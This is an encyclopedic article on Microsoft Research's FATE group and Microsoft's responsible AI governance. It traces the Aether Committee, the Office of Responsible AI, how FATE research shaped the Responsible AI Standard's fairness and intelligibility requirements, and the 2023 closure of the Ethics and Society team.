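# Microsoft Research's FATE Group and Microsoft's Responsible AI Governance

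## FATE and the bodies that govern AI at Microsoft, to 2019

FATE, which stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, is a group at Microsoft Research that studies how artificial intelligence affects people and societies. The group works mainly in New York, publishes its research openly and has no formal power over Microsoft's products. But its members have advised the people who govern AI inside the company and helped write the rules that product teams must follow. They did much of this through the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on AI ethics, and alongside the Office of Responsible AI, the policy office that writes the rules. Most public information about these arrangements comes from Microsoft or from people who took part in them, so claims about influence need some care.

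### The research group

Kate Crawford, Hanna Wallach and Fernando Diaz founded FATE at Microsoft's New York lab, probably in 2015. The group's web page, Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017), goes back only to 20 March 2017. That same day, Social Media Collective's *FATE postdoctoral position opens at MSR NYC* (2017) was already advertising a one-year post and listed Crawford, Wallach and Solon Barocas among the members. Crawford's own account is better evidence for the founding date. On a podcast from Microsoft Research (2018) in February 2018, she described the group as "coming into its third year" and later as three years old, which suggest early 2016 and early 2015 respectively.

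Wallach's recollections fit either date. Microsoft's *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015) records that she spoke on those subjects at NIPS 2014, a leading machine-learning conference. In early 2019 she said in TWIML AI's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach* that she had turned to these questions about four years earlier. She told Microsoft Research (2025) that she had first planned to give them perhaps one day a week.

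FATE had four people in early 2018. Diaz, who had left for Spotify, returned to Microsoft that June to lead a new FATE group in Montreal. Microsoft Research announced the group as part of the expansion of its lab there. In a 2018 interview with Microsoft Research, Diaz called the group a "sibling organization" of the one in New York and said that computer scientists needed sociologists and anthropologists to show them what they had failed to measure.

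The New York members had different research backgrounds. Wallach had used machine learning to study social processes, mostly through text. Jenn Wortman Vaughan, who joined the lab in 2012, began in the mathematical theory of learning and moved towards experiments on how people understand models. Barocas works on the ethics and policy of automated decisions. Crawford studies the social effects of AI and co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. All four were still on FATE's page in May 2026, along with the researcher Miro Dudík and a few others. Microsoft Research's *FATE* staff list gives Wallach's title as vice president and distinguished scientist, a senior rank in the company, although the group has no regulatory role.

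In an early project, Crawford, Wallach, Diaz and their colleague Sarah Bird studied software that runs experiments on its users. Crawford explained that a traffic app has to spread drivers over several routes, so it sends some of them the slower way. A commuter might lose a few minutes, but the delay could be serious for a parent driving a sick child to hospital, and the parent has no obvious way to refuse. The researchers wanted to know what consent could mean in such a system, a question that involves both engineering and ethics.

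A group like this controls its own research. The 2017 job notice advertised an open publications policy and the freedom for postdoctoral researchers to define their own agendas. Wallach has said she chose Microsoft because it was the only employer she was considering that wanted her to continue the same research. Product teams could also consult the group. Crawford described teams coming to her and Wallach because they worried that a system might discriminate or were unsure about the data behind it. She did not describe any requirement that teams consult the researchers or follow their advice.

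FATE has no authority to approve or block products or to set binding rules for engineers. In a training course on AI governance, Microsoft names three central bodies: the Senior Leadership Team, the Office of Responsible AI and the Aether Committee. FATE is not among them. The Senior Leadership Team, made up of the chief executive's top managers, sets the company's AI principles and makes the final decision on the most sensitive, novel and significant cases.

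### The Aether Committee and the six principles

Eric Horvitz, a director of Microsoft Research, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, co-founded Aether, an advisory body, to bring together experts in research, engineering, ethics, law and policy. Horvitz chaired it. By April 2019 it had more than 100 employees as members, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019).

Accounts differ on what prompted the company to act. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) emphasizes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users attacked it until it produced offensive replies, and Microsoft apologized. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* begins its account with a speech and an article by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, also in 2016. The accounts are compatible, and neither shows that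 any one event led directly to the committee.

The Aether Committee's founding year is also uncertain. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, and Microsoft's 2020 statement *Our approach to responsible AI* both give 2016. Yet Horvitz's page also treats 2017 as the committee's first year, and Microsoft Research's *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* describes Aether as recently announced. MIT Sloan Management Review gives 2017, and Axios's chronology points to the summer of that year. Perhaps Horvitz and Smith set up the committee in 2016 and Microsoft announced it in 2017, but that is an inference.

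In 2017 and 2018 Aether stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", and Horvitz's page keeps that version, but Microsoft's 2020 statement gives the name as "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research". Sources also differ on who founded it. In *Satya Nadella email to employees*, sent in March 2018, Nadella credited Smith and Harry Shum, then head of AI and research, and did not mention Horvitz in that sentence. Axios reported that Smith and Shum led Aether "at the executive level", which would be consistent with Horvitz running the committee under two executive sponsors.

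Aether did most of its detailed work in smaller working groups, each co-chaired by experts in its field. By 2020 there were six, on sensitive uses, bias and fairness, intelligibility and explanation, reliability and safety, human-AI interaction, and engineering practices. Each group studied unsettled problems and turned its conclusions into something product teams could use, such as a tool or a set of recommended practices. Members could also advise teams directly. Microsoft credits the working groups with tools such as Fairlearn, a software package for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently.

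The committee also helped to develop the company's AI principles. Microsoft adopted a first set in 2016 and published the present six in 2018, in the book *The Future Computed*. Horvitz's 2022 lecture slides list them as fairness, reliability, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Fairness, transparency and accountability are also in FATE's name, but this is weak evidence of a connection, because researchers outside Microsoft were using the same words. A workshop with all three in its title had met at NIPS by the end of Wallach's first year at the company. The principles were too general to settle hard cases. An engineer told to make a system fair still has to work out which people it might harm and how much harm is too much.

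### Sensitive Uses, from Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

The Sensitive Uses review was Aether's way of dealing with such cases. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for picking out the AI applications that needed special scrutiny before release. An application qualifies if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any one of the following:

- causing a person significant physical or psychological injury;
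- seriously harming a person's legal position or life opportunities, for instance their immigration status or their access to credit, education, employment, housing or healthcare;
- restricting a person's human rights, including privacy, free expression, free movement and freedom from discrimination.

The test covers misuse as well as intended use, so a team can't avoid review by citing a harmless purpose. It determines only whether a case needs a closer look, so a medical system could meet the second criterion and still go ahead.

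A review committee with mixed expertise then examined the case, compared it with earlier decisions and drew up guidance for the product team. Difficult or novel cases went to the full Aether Committee. If questions remained, Aether took them to the Senior Leadership Team, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. In this period Aether therefore both advised the company in general and reviewed particular cases. According to Horvitz's page, the review could block a deployment, so "advisory" slightly understates Aether's role, although senior leadership had the final say.

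In one well-documented case, Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted to run facial recognition in real time on body cameras and dashboard cameras during patrols. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (Microsoft, 2021) recounts that the company judged this use premature, partly because facial recognition on patrol has to work in uncontrolled conditions. The reviewers also concluded that society needed to debate the practice and that legislators needed to act first. Microsoft dates this red line to 2018, when Aether was still responsible for the review. Broader claims from that year are less certain. CIO Dive reported Horvitz as saying that Microsoft had systematically ended sales to customers who would violate its human rights commitments, then updated the article with a clarification and a company statement.

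In 2019 the Sensitive Uses review moved to the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), which Aether had helped to form. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, came to lead it. ORA's first duty is to set company-wide policy on AI and define who is responsible for what. It also runs the review, trains employees, helps customers adopt responsible practices, and works on laws and standards outside the company. In the fall of 2019 Microsoft issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that ORA maintains.

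Employees report any use that meets the criteria to ORA, which sorts the reports and deliberates in full when no earlier case offers a precedent. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* divides the process into identification, assessment and mitigation. ORA handled more than two hundred reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, and the pace increased from March 2020 as teams tried to apply AI to problems caused by Covid-19. Microsoft did not say how many proposals it refused or restricted, so the total doesn't show how strict the reviews were.

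Aether kept its advisory role and concentrated on newer problems. It later organized what it calls Laser studies, in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. In two of these, they examined GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the product teams guidance months before release. A separate group, Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, built the systems and tools that teams used to follow ORA's process.

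By May 2023, Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council, which oversees this work across the company. Crampton described it in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. Smith chairs the Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Its meetings bring together the research, policy and engineering teams that work on responsible AI, including Aether and ORA, and the business leaders who must carry out the policies. Crampton reports to Smith, and Scott oversees Microsoft Research, which includes FATE. FATE's work could therefore reach the Council through Scott, but this link does not give the group a vote, and Crampton did not name it among the participants.

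### How FATE's members reached Aether

The strongest link between FATE and this system is through two people, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan. Wallach became co-chair of Aether's working group on fairness in early 2018. She has called this a big transition in her career, because until then she had worked almost entirely inside Microsoft Research. By 2020 Wortman Vaughan co-chaired the working group on interpretability, according to Microsoft Research's *Fairness and interpretability in AI*. Interpretability, or intelligibility, is how well people can understand what an AI system does. Wortman Vaughan later called the group the transparency working group, and by then its subject also included documents that explain a dataset or a product's limits to the people who rely on it.

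Wallach and Wortman Vaughan held these posts as individual experts, not for FATE as a group, and other parts of Microsoft Research had similar access. Saleema Amershi, a principal researcher there, co-chaired the working group on human-AI interaction. A 2020 overview by Amershi, Kamar and colleagues describes Microsoft researchers in general as leading and taking part in Aether's work. Horvitz, who chaired the committee, was a director of Microsoft Research.

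A co-chair also could not issue rules. Once ORA existed, an idea from a FATE paper had to win over colleagues in a working group, and then ORA had to write it into policy. The working group or ORA could change the idea or drop it. Co-chairs had an advantage because ORA drafted the Standard in close collaboration with Aether's experts, so they could take part in both the working group's discussions and ORA's.

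In 2020 Microsoft Research wrote that Wallach and Wortman Vaughan "help inform" the company's approach. Five years later Wortman Vaughan made a much stronger claim, recalling that their research had been "feeding directly into company policy". This is a participant's memory, given on her employer's podcast, but Wallach offered a reason to find it plausible. She said that when she joined the working group, responsible AI was so new that engineering and policy staff had no established practice to rely on, so research had a large part to play.

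## How FATE research entered the Responsible AI Standard, 2019 to 2022

Version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft published in June 2022, is the best place to check Wortman Vaughan's claim that research fed into company policy. Microsoft also released a Reference Guide that lists the academic work behind this version and notes what each item contributed. Readers can use the two documents together to trace several FATE papers to particular rules.

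### The structure of version 2

The Standard has four levels. At the top are Microsoft's six AI principles, and below them are 17 goals, which describe the outcomes that teams must aim for. Most goals have numbered requirements, the steps a team has to take. The lowest level, "tools and practices", consists of recommendations. The principle of fairness, for example, has three goals:

- F1, on quality of service: a system should work about equally well for different demographic groups.
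- F2, on allocation: a system that affects access to such things as jobs, credit, housing or healthcare should keep differences in outcomes between groups small.
- F3, on representation: a system that describes or depicts people should avoid stereotyping, demeaning or erasing groups.

F1 alone has nine requirements. For the privacy, security and accessibility goals, by contrast, Microsoft simply refers teams to standards it already had.

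A team starts by completing an Impact Assessment, a form describing the system, the people it may affect and the harms it could cause. In the template Microsoft (2022) released with the Standard, teams must also name the groups they are prioritizing under each fairness goal, or explain why they think the goal doesn't apply. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts.

A core working group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers, wrote version 2 over about a year. Microsoft did not name them in the guide, so readers can't tell from it how many came from FATE.

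### The fairness checklist

For some years, FATE members had been asking product teams what they needed. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that researchers were often solving different problems from the ones teams faced. People also kept asking Wallach, as co-chair of Aether's fairness group, about building a tool that would make systems fair at the press of a button. According to Microsoft Research, a podcast about checklists persuaded her that people asking for software really wanted a framework for thinking.

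Checklists have a mixed history. Airline pilots have skipped items, and surgeons at first refused to use them, often because they had not been involved in the design. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues, including Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, therefore designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. The researchers held 14 interviews, then two rounds of workshops with 19 and then 21 participants. Participants marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes, and the researchers revised the list after each round.

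The interviews showed that fairness work depended largely on individuals who cared about it. One participant felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. Many participants thought a checklist would give such people a legitimate moment to raise a concern if it fitted the team's existing work and managers supported it.

The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* covers six stages, from first idea to maintenance after launch. Microsoft states in the Reference Guide that many of the checklist's elements "became requirements of the Responsible AI Standard", and a comparison of the two texts supports this. The checklist includes harms of allocation, quality of service, stereotyping, denigration, and over- or underrepresentation, and the Standard's Goals F1 to F3 cover almost the same list. But some items became obligations, some became advice,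 and one has no equivalent in the fairness goals.

| Checklist, 2020 | Fairness goals, 2022 | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider demographic groups and their intersections | Identify groups by single factors and by combinations of factors | Required |
| Define fairness criteria and acceptable deviations | Set a maximum difference between groups (F1 and F2) | Required |
| Seek the views of people in affected groups | Work with members of those groups | Recommended |
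| Document data sets, for instance in datasheets | Record how well the data represent each group in a datasheet (F1 and F2) | Recommended |
| Consider abandoning development if the team can't reduce the harm | None | None |

The researchers left numerical thresholds out of the checklist because they wanted to start conversations and avoid box-ticking, and some participants had warned that teams would game any fixed number. Teams have to comply with the Standard, however, and under Requirement F1.4 they must document "the target maximum (absolute or relative) performance difference between groups". Microsoft did not set a company-wide number, so each team chooses its own target. This leaves room for judgment but also lets a team choose a target it expects to meet.

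Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and others in Aether's fairness group had drafted the starter version of the checklist, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Crampton, Horvitz and the group's members. The research and the policy work overlapped from the beginning, so the checklist was not simply a FATE finding that policy staff later adopted. This overlap makes FATE's influence more plausible, but its contribution harder to separate from Aether's.

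### Disaggregated evaluation and the speech recognition study

F1 and F2 both rely on disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring a system's performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why this matters with a test set of 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every group A example right and every group B example wrong still scores 90% overall.

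The arithmetic is easy, but evaluators have to make several design choices. They can try to show that a gap exists or find its cause. They can test a whole product or one component, before or after release, in a laboratory or in real use. It also matters who does the testing. Outsiders may be more credible and notice things that developers miss, but they usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. Developers know how the system works and can test it before anyone gets hurt.

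*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (March 2020) shows what these choices involve. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, from Stanford and Georgetown, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in five places in the United States. They matched 2,141 short clips from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio.

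Their measure was the word error rate. It compares a machine transcript with a human one:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of added words and *N* the number of words in the human transcript. A rate of 0.27 means about 27 errors for every 100 words spoken.

| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
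|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five systems | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft's system | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Microsoft's system, identical phrases | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.9 |

Microsoft's system was the most accurate of the five, yet it made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. A single average could have hidden this gap. If white speakers had supplied 90% of the test clips, the overall error rate would have been about 0.16, almost the same as the rate for white speakers alone. Error rates also varied by combination of race and gender, averaging 0.41 for Black men, 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for white men and 0.17 for white women across the five systems.

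Speech recognition combines an acoustic model, which deals with sounds, and a language model, which predicts likely words. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in exactly the same words (last row of the table), so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. This suggests that the acoustic models were the cause, probably because their training data had too few recordings of Black speakers. The Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, so some of the gap could be regional. But errors also rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a clip, which suggests that region was not the main reason.

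On the same figures, whether Microsoft's system passes depends on the limit a team chooses under F1.4. If the team allowed an absolute difference of up to 0.10, the system would fail on the interview clips and pass on the identical phrases, although the ratio was about the same in both. With a maximum ratio of 1.5, the system would fail both tests.

Microsoft acknowledged that its testing before release "had not accounted satisfactorily for the rich diversity of speech". It hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied data, which raised questions about how to approach communities respectfully. In its June 2022 announcement, the company wrote that the Standard "records the pattern we followed" in this work. The announcement did not report new error rates, so it doesn't show how far the gap had closed.

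The prompt came from outside the company. By March 2020 Wallach had co-chaired Aether's fairness group for about two years, and she and her colleagues had already studied how teams handle fairness, but Microsoft's speech team still had not tested its product adequately. The paper by Barocas and colleagues appeared a year after the Stanford study and cites it. In its note on that paper in the Reference Guide, Microsoft explains that F1 and F2 outline how to perform a disaggregated evaluation and that the paper describes the choices involved, but it does not credit the paper with the requirements.

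F1 now requires a speech team to identify groups at risk, check whether its data include them, choose metrics and targets, run the test and reconsider the design if there are gaps. The team must then document any "justifiable factors", such as background noise, and tell customers about any remaining differences. F1 itself does not forbid releasing a system that misses its target.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google, New York University and MIT, argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect real disparities between them. It recommends that evaluators state their assumptions about what causes the differences and adjust for other factors. Teams can do some of this under F1's provision for justifiable factors, but they could also use the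 provision to excuse gaps they ought to fix.

### Datasheets and intelligibility

The link between FATE and Goal A4, on data governance, is looser. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru, Crawford, Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and others proposed a general template for documenting the data used to train and test AI systems. Microsoft lists the paper beside A4 in the guide, along with two outside proposals for documenting data. A4 requires teams to "define and document procedures for the collection and processing of data" and to record how they evaluated each data set. Teams can use FATE's template for part of this work, but A4 doesn't require a datasheet. The word appears only in recommendations under F1 and F2.

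Microsoft writes that two studies of intelligibility influenced its decision to require evaluations under Goal T1, which applies to systems that inform decisions by or about people. Both studies had shown that intuitions about what people will understand can be wrong.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur, Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and others, studied how data scientists use tools for understanding machine learning models. The researchers held six pilot interviews to identify common problems in data scientists' work, then watched 11 practitioners look for such problems with one of two popular tools. InterpretML was set up to build models simple enough to inspect directly, while SHAP produces explanations of complex models after training. Participants often misread the tools' charts but still tended to trust the tools. Some used a chart to justify a doubtful result they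 should have questioned, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A survey of 197 practitioners largely supported these findings.

The other study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), tested members of the public. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, including Wallach and Wortman Vaughan, asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features of an apartment, and saw either its internal weights or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But seeing a model's weights made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

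T1 follows from this fairly directly. Teams must define a way to check whether the people who make decisions with a system, and the people those decisions affect, "can interpret the relevant system responses reasonably well". They must run the check before release and decide how often to repeat it. Microsoft left "reasonably well" for each team to define. It also recommends InterpretML as an aid under T1, even though Kaur and her colleagues had watched data scientists misread its charts. The recommendation is consistent with that finding because teams that use the tool must still check whether it helped.

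### How strong is the evidence of influence?

Six of the Reference Guide's 22 entries have authors from FATE, a large share for a small group. Nine come from outside Microsoft, and seven are by other people at the company.

Wallach and Wortman Vaughan co-wrote all six FATE entries. Horvitz comes next, with four entries in all. All three led Aether or one of its working groups, which suggests that influence came through a few individuals more than through FATE as a whole.

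Microsoft credits a 2020 report from two German organizations, the VDE engineering association and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, with influencing the Standard's four-level structure. The Impact Assessment's stakeholder analysis came from Value Sensitive Design, a method that Batya Friedman and David Hendry set out in a 2019 book. FATE's clearest contributions are narrower: the content of the fairness requirements and the decision to make teams test intelligibility.

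All of this comes from Microsoft, which chose the entries, wrote the notes and had an interest in showing that its rules were based on research. The company also described the guide as "by no means exhaustive", and the count could understate FATE's role. For example, the guide omits the 2018 study by Holstein and colleagues, although four of its five authors worked at Microsoft Research. The guide also lists the first version of the Standard, Microsoft's internal studies of product teams and the proposed EU AI Act as influences. Successive drafts of the Standard would be better evidence, because they would show whether a requirement was already there before anyone cited a paper for it.

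### What teams found difficult

While the core group worked on version 2, FATE researchers examined whether teams could carry out the evaluations that F1 and F2 would require. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies. They interviewed a product manager from each team and then led workshops in which seven of the teams designed a disaggregated evaluation. The companies were anonymous and participants volunteered, so the results don't describe compliance at Microsoft, but they do show the difficulties teams face when they attempt these evaluations.

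Most teams had no standard measure of good performance. On a fraud detection project, the customers were the companies that ran the payment platforms, and the technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric." The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the choice. Teams also struggled to decide which groups to examine. Most had no way to consult affected people, so they drew on their own experience. Some prioritized problems that were easy to fix or might cause bad publicity. One team considered British English speakers because it could help them quickly, though they were unlikely to be among the worst served.

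Teams also had trouble getting demographic data because privacy rules restricted its collection. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues to supply it, but one participant pointed out that the data would then come from people who type and talk like the system's builders.

Managers wanted evidence of harm before they would fund an evaluation, but teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. A compulsory standard can help because teams no longer have to prove that a problem exists before they look for one, but it doesn't provide the budget or settle which groups take priority. Participants wanted a company-wide list of groups that each team could adapt. F1 instead requires teams to identify and rank the groups themselves, and recommends that they consult specialists and the people affected.

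Madaio and colleagues doubted that central guidance would solve this, since a company that puts its most valuable customers first might do the same in its list. Several of them returned to the problem in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a study of how practitioners adapt the fairness checklist to their own products. They argued that general resources may not be specific enough to use. The difficulty has persisted in the wider industry. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports that measures of fairness still vary widely between projects and that many teams have no formal technique.

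## The closure of the Ethics and Society team in 2023, and how FATE's position differed

Until 2023, Microsoft's Ethics and Society team tackled this difficulty one product at a time. It worked in the company's AI product organization, inside a group called Cognition that, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, researches and builds AI services. The team helped designers and engineers decide what Microsoft's AI principles meant for their products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which first reported the closure, quotes a former employee on why this was needed. The employee said product staff would read the principles from ORA and not see how they applied, so the team had to show them and "create rules in areas where there were none".

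### Design work and the Judgment Call game

Ethics work in the product organization was closely tied to design from the start. Mira Lane, an artist and computer scientist, told Halmi in *Role Models in AI* that a vice president starting an AI business group had asked her to run his design team. She agreed on the condition that she also got the ethics group. The head of Ethics and Society later wrote Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, an essay introducing the team's public toolkit. By then the team included user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists.

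The best-known item in the toolkit was a card game, Judgment Call. Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game* explains that players choose a real or fictional product and list the people it affects directly, affects indirectly or leaves out. They then draw cards that give them a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating, and write a product review from that stakeholder's point of view. For example, a player might have to write as a rejected applicant who gives a hiring tool a poor rating for fairness. The game made it easier for people who avoid conflict to start an awkward conversation, though the team's head warned that it could not replace research with real users. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) drew on Value Sensitive Design, as Microsoft's Impact Assessment later did.

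The toolkit had two other parts. In a Community Jury, people whom a technology would affect question the product team for up to about three hours, with a neutral moderator. In harms modeling, a team lists the ways its product could hurt people and rates each harm for severity, scale, probability and frequency. Three of the four categories of harm closely match the criteria for a Sensitive Uses review. The fourth, damage to democratic and social structures, goes beyond those criteria. Microsoft still recommends harms modeling in developer documentation that is also called *Responsible innovation*.

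Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, described its daily work in Brown Alumni Magazine's *The Ethics Team* (2020). She would join people who had spent months on a product and ask them to brainstorm every way it could do harm. That year she worked on Custom Voice, a service for making realistic synthetic voices, and her team consulted voice actors about it. Microsoft then limited the service to companies it had vetted, which had to confirm that the actors had given written consent. When one company wanted to recreate the voices of dead people, Lo's team decided against it because those people could not have agreed to a use they had never imagined.

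The team could therefore affect who got to use a product and for what. When Microsoft announced version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard in 2022, it cited the controls on this voice service as one example.

### From about 30 people to none

The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. In October 2022 Microsoft reduced it to about seven in a reorganization. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting that followed, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision. He told the team that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". Because of that, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the company.

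An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, because the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society. "I don't think I will," he answered. But he also said the team would not go away and was "evolving", with more of its work passing to the product teams.

Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article, covers the months that followed. The remaining members joined daily meetings with the people rushing to launch Bing's chatbot. In December, Montgomery emailed them that their work was still vital. After the launch in February, they recorded concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its mistakes or take it for a human.

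On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told the team in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating it. The Times dates the layoff to mid-March, but Platformer gives the hour of the call, so its date is probably right. One employee told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the overall design of AI products and exposed the business and "human beings to risk".

### The memo on Bing Image Creator

The sharpest factual dispute is about a 2022 memo on Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that this could harm artists financially and that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. It also objected to OpenAI's terms, which gave users full ownership of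 images that might closely copy someone else's work.

The team suggested blocking the names of living artists in prompts and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made other changes, but Platformer does not report what they were, so readers can't judge whether they would have helped artists.

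A similar disagreement arose over the Bing chatbot. Three people told The New York Times that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used. Crampton, the head of ORA, said that key people had access to the training data, which leaves open whether the ethics experts were among them. Five current and former employees also said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow ORA's guidelines. If they were right, written rules alone would not fix the problem, and Microsoft was closing a team that helped people apply them.

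### Microsoft's reply and its staffing figures

Crampton gave a fuller answer in a May 2023 post for Microsoft. She explained that in 2022 the company had invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service and moved members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs.

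These figures show that Microsoft was still working on AI ethics, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone was still doing what Ethics and Society had done. Crampton did not break down the 350 people by task, and they included people in policy, research and sales as well as engineering. She compared the total only with 2017, when the work was just starting, so the total could have risen or fallen since 2020. The figure of seven covers only the last step, after most of the team had already gone. Neither Crampton nor Platformer reported how many of those who moved could still spend time on ethics.

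Crampton mainly argued that Microsoft had learned from privacy, security and accessibility that a single team could not do this work for the whole company. It had therefore put a senior leader in charge of the work in each core business group and trained a network of "champions" among other employees. This argument is reasonable, since even 30 people could not have examined every Microsoft product. It is weaker as an explanation of the closure, because a company can have both a dedicated team and people doing this work in each business group. The World Economic Forum had described Microsoft's model as central teams supporting people throughout the business.

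Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that the dispersed arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the central team. An ethics specialist inside a product team may well report to the manager who has to ship the product, and has fewer colleagues to back an objection.

Montgomery's recorded words are better evidence of the reason for the 2022 cut than Crampton's post. He was explaining the decision to the people it affected, and he cited pressure to release OpenAI's models. Crampton was defending the decision in public seven months later. The two explanations can both be true, because executives in a hurry might sincerely think that specialists work faster inside product teams. The team's final closure also came during company-wide layoffs of about 10,000 people.

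### What Microsoft closed, and what it kept

Many news outlets described the closure too broadly. Gizmodo ran the headline *Microsoft Scraps Entire Ethical AI Team Amid AI Boom*, and Popular Science ran *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. Trusted Reviews' *Microsoft gives AI ethics team the chop* said that the company "doesn't have a team dedicated to AI ethics". Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, wrote that Microsoft no longer had a central team of ethicists researching the potential harms of AI.

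FATE was effectively such a team, although not all its members are ethicists. *Post Doc Researcher FATE*, Microsoft Research's advertisement for a two-year post starting in July 2022, lists seven members in New York and four close collaborators in Montreal. The group was therefore recruiting the year Ethics and Society shrank, and it still exists. Microsoft also had the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, an applied science team that Hanna Wallach founded in 2022.

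Platformer's original claim was narrower and more accurate. Platformer reported that Microsoft had lost its dedicated team for tying AI principles to product design, but that three other groups were still working on AI risks. The report named ORA as one surviving group but did not mention FATE, an omission that may have helped the broader claim spread.

The two groups had different jobs:

| | Ethics and Society | FATE |
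|---|---|---|
| Place in the company | AI product organization | Microsoft Research |
| Daily task | Helping designers and engineers with particular products | Research on questions the members choose |
| Output | Workshops, toolkits, memos and limits on how customers use a product | Papers, checklists and evaluation methods |
| Audience | Mainly Microsoft's product teams | Mainly other researchers, and through them practitioners and policy staff |
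| Channel to the rules | Mostly advice on individual products | Members who co-chaired Aether working groups and helped ORA with the Standard |
| Exposure to release schedules | High; its last members met the Bing team daily | Low; no product launch depends on a paper |

The two groups' work overlapped somewhat. Ethics and Society released its tools to the public, and FATE's members sometimes advised product teams. Sarah Bird, whom Microsoft counts among FATE's founding researchers, contributed to the Standard and led product development of the fairness software Fairlearn.

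Still, FATE could not simply take over the other team's work. Parts of the fairness checklist took two years to become requirements, and someone advising on an image generator before its launch doesn't have that long. Through such requirements, FATE's ideas could apply across the company, while Ethics and Society could handle a request that no general rule covered, such as the one to recreate dead people's voices.

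### Did a research post protect FATE?

FATE may have survived because it was in research, but this is an inference, since none of Platformer, the Times or Crampton offers that explanation. It is plausible because Montgomery described pressure to ship products, and FATE had none to ship. The 2022 job advertisement also promised that a postdoctoral researcher could "pursue their own research agenda", which would be hard to offer in a team working towards a launch.

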